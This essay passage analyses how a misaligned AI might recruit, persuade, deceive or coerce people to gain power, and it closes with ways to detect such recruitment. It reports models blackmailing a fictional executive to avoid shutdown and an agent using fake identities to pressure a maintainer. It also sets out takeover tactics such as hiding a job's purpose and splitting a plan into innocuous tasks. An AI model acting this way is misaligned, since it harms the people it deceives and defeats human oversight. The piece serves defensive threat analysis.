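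An AI employer also has to check whether anyone did the work. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the task listings required photographs as proof and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. Checking a flower delivery this way is manageable, but judging whether a hired electrician has wired a substation safely is much harder. These services also provide little evidence that an AI could hire people with rare skills. Median pay on RentAHuman in February was $25 per worker.

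### Persuasion

An AI with no money could try to talk people into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 people, that compared AI with human persuaders. In the first three, participants gave a score out of 100 for how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then scored their agreement again.

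The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how quickly it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. An AI that had to pass for a human recruiter might also need to write at human speed.

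In the last experiment, an AI competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Part of that gap came from more people giving, and the rest came from larger gifts. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That difference is more relevant to recruitment than the overall gap, because someone recruiting an accomplice mainly needs people to agree.

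Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from helping with a crime. A donor loses at most a pound, does something friends would approve of, and finishes within minutes, whereas an accomplice risks prison and may have days to change their mind or ask a friend about the stranger who keeps messaging them.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of the earlier conversation on donations. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The fading wouldn't matter for a job that takes an afternoon, but an AI that relied on persuaded people to maintain its power supply would have to keep persuading them. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

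Strangers sometimes recruit people for serious crimes by text message. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser had arranged the attack over Telegram with people linked to Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. Police caught the men, and the organiser received a 17-year prison sentence.

A recruiter's main danger is that someone goes to the police before anyone agrees to help. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time, and each person agrees with probability $a$, reports the approach with probability $r$, and otherwise ignores it. The chance of finding a helper before anyone reports is

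$$P=\frac{a}{a+r}$$

If one person in 1,000 agrees to help and one in 100 reports the approach, a recruiter has about a 9% chance of finding a helper before being reported. An AI three times as persuasive would have a 23% chance. If the plan needs three helpers, the chance of finding them all before a report is less than 0.1% for the first recruiter and 1.2% for the more persuasive one.

These probabilities are invented, and the formula assumes that one report is enough to stop the plan. Police who receive a screenshot of a strange message may do nothing. But the formula's result depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $r$, so cutting reports to a third helps a recruiter as much as tripling the number who agree. The easiest way to cut reports is to hide what the job is for.

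### Deceit

The United States built the first atomic bombs with the help of tens of thousands of people who didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, employment peaked at around 80,000 in 1945. Supervisors taught young women, many of them straight from school, to turn dials to keep needles within a certain range, but didn't tell them that their machines were separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Most workers learned what the factories were for when the news of Hiroshima broke.

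Workers can refuse to take part in a harmful plan only if they recognise it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project's bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. A dial operator at Oak Ridge didn't know enough to make that choice. But knowing the purpose doesn't make refusal likely, since nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. Many people at Oak Ridge might also have stayed if they had known, because they wanted to win the war.

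An AI would struggle to copy Oak Ridge on that scale. The project had a government behind it, with guards, censors and informers among the staff, and the war gave everyone a good reason not to ask questions. But an AI could divide up the work itself, so no human would need to know the whole plan. On the Manhattan Project, some scientists and officials had to know the purpose in order to do this, and any of them could have talked.

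Deceived people can carry out even the final step of an attack. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought it was a prank for a video show. The men who hired them had previously paid them to play similar pranks on other people.

Hiding who the employer is takes much less effort. Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said it wouldn't lead with being an AI in a job advert because that would probably deter good candidates. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings on RentAHuman described the requester as human, including all 99 that came through the interface for software.

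Deceit works less well on people who check what they receive. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it.

A human attacker has succeeded with much the same method. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its volunteer maintainer was too slow and should share control. Jia Tan eventually got that control and added a hidden way into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The deception took more than two years of work on one project, but an AI agent could attempt it on hundreds of projects at once, so one maintainer's good judgement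 is only modestly reassuring.

### Coercion

Workers can be indispensable and still have no choice about working. In the summer of 1944, foreign civilians and prisoners of war made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce, more than seven million people, most of whom were there by force. Germany couldn't have sustained its war economy without them, but this gave them hardly any power. Concentration camp prisoners assembled the V-2 rocket, one of the most complicated weapons of the time, in tunnels near Nordhausen. Some sabotaged parts, and the SS hanged prisoners it suspected. About a third of the 60,000 prisoners who passed through the camp and its branches died.

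Forced labour is still common. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, and South-East Asia's scam compounds rely partly on trafficked workers.

Coerced workers can still limit what their captors achieve. They tend to do as little as they can get away with, and skilled sabotage is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. An overseer can weigh the cotton someone has picked but can't easily tell whether an engineer is really trying to repair a lithography machine. Coercion therefore works best for simple jobs with easily measured results. An AI that understood the repair and watched every step through a camera could make coercion work for more difficult jobs.

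Coercion also needs enforcers. A government that misuses AI already has police and prisons, but a misaligned AI would first have to hire or deceive guards, or build robots to do the job. Coercion is therefore a much more immediate danger from misuse than from an AI acting alone.

An AI system could use blackmail to coerce people without needing guards. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, AI models at a fictional company could read emails revealing that the executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Several models from different developers, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose him in most runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options. Because the executive was fictional, the test also provides little evidence about whether a victim would give in. Real victims can confess or go to the police, and they have more reason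 to do so each time the blackmailer makes another demand.

### Cameras and earpieces

An AI that could recruit people but not experts might still get skilled work done by directing its recruits through the cameras and earpieces that Cotra and Lee discuss. Cotra imagines an AI population that depends on only about a thousand unskilled workers directed this way. She thinks a milestone like this may matter more to policymakers than complete self-sufficiency.

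At $50,000 a year each, a thousand people would cost $50 million, which many companies could afford, as could an AI that had made money from fraud. Lee objects that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI wouldn't need people, because it could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. This would be true if the robots could do the work, but Cotra's thousand people would do the jobs that robots couldn't.

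Lee also doubts that people would put up with it. As a claim about work, this seems too optimistic. For years, warehouse workers have worn headsets through which a computer tells them which shelf to go to and how many boxes to pick. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes an employee at Luna's shop who called it "the easiest job I've ever had". But Luna forgot its own attendance policy, so the shop is a poor guide to what working for a strict AI manager would be like.

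But Lee was talking about a whole society run by an AI, which people might resist even if they would accept an AI as a shift manager. Warehouse workers can resign, and they know which company they work for. Luna's staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protection from Andon Labs. Many people who would follow an AI's instructions under those conditions would probably stop if they learned that the AI had seized power, so an AI would have a strong reason to make the work look like an ordinary job for as long as possible.

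Workers who need constant instructions would also be easy to stop. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy mugs from Luna's shop while Luna was offline. The employee couldn't accept any payment because nobody had authorised it. If an AI's helpers relied on earpieces for everything, cutting off their communications could halt the work at once, without anyone having to persuade them to strike.

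### Making recruitment easier to detect

Workers would have a better chance of recognising a harmful plan if they knew who was hiring them. A rule that AI agents must identify themselves would help with honest ones, but a misaligned AI could lie. A hiring site could instead label each job by how it was submitted. RentAHuman already records whether a request came through its website or its interface for software. However, this label would not identify an AI that used the website through an ordinary browser.

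Sites can also screen the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting signs such as requests to create accounts or move the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with only one false alarm. They would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after studying these ones. RentAHuman may also have few people to review suspicious cases, as Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists only three people on the site's team.

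Screening listings one by one can't catch a harmful plan that has been split into harmless tasks. Somebody asked to photograph an electricity substation might not be concerned, but would probably worry if they learned that the same customer had ordered pictures of 40 others. Hiring sites could show workers a customer's other jobs and give them a way to report concerns. For this to work, each account would have to belong to an identifiable person or company. One account on RentAHuman posted its 20 jobs under three names, including "User" and "Claude". Sites would also have to share information, or a customer could order ten photographs from each of four sites.

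A bank or hiring site could also check an AI agent's payments by requiring a person to approve the larger ones. The threshold would need to be high enough that this person has time to read each request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* listed limits on spending authority among the problems that any market where agents hire people has to solve, and found no general standard for how agents should recruit people and verify their work.

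Cotra suggests that a misaligned AI attempting a takeover would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. For example, an agent that hired technicians to install generators and server racks with no clear business reason would be much more worrying than one that ordered something routine, such as flowers.

Recruitment would be hardest to detect inside a legitimate company that had already put an AI in charge of hiring. The adverts, contracts and wages would all be genuine, so neither a hiring site nor a bank would see anything unusual. Only people within the company who understood its business well could notice that it was employing technicians it didn't need.
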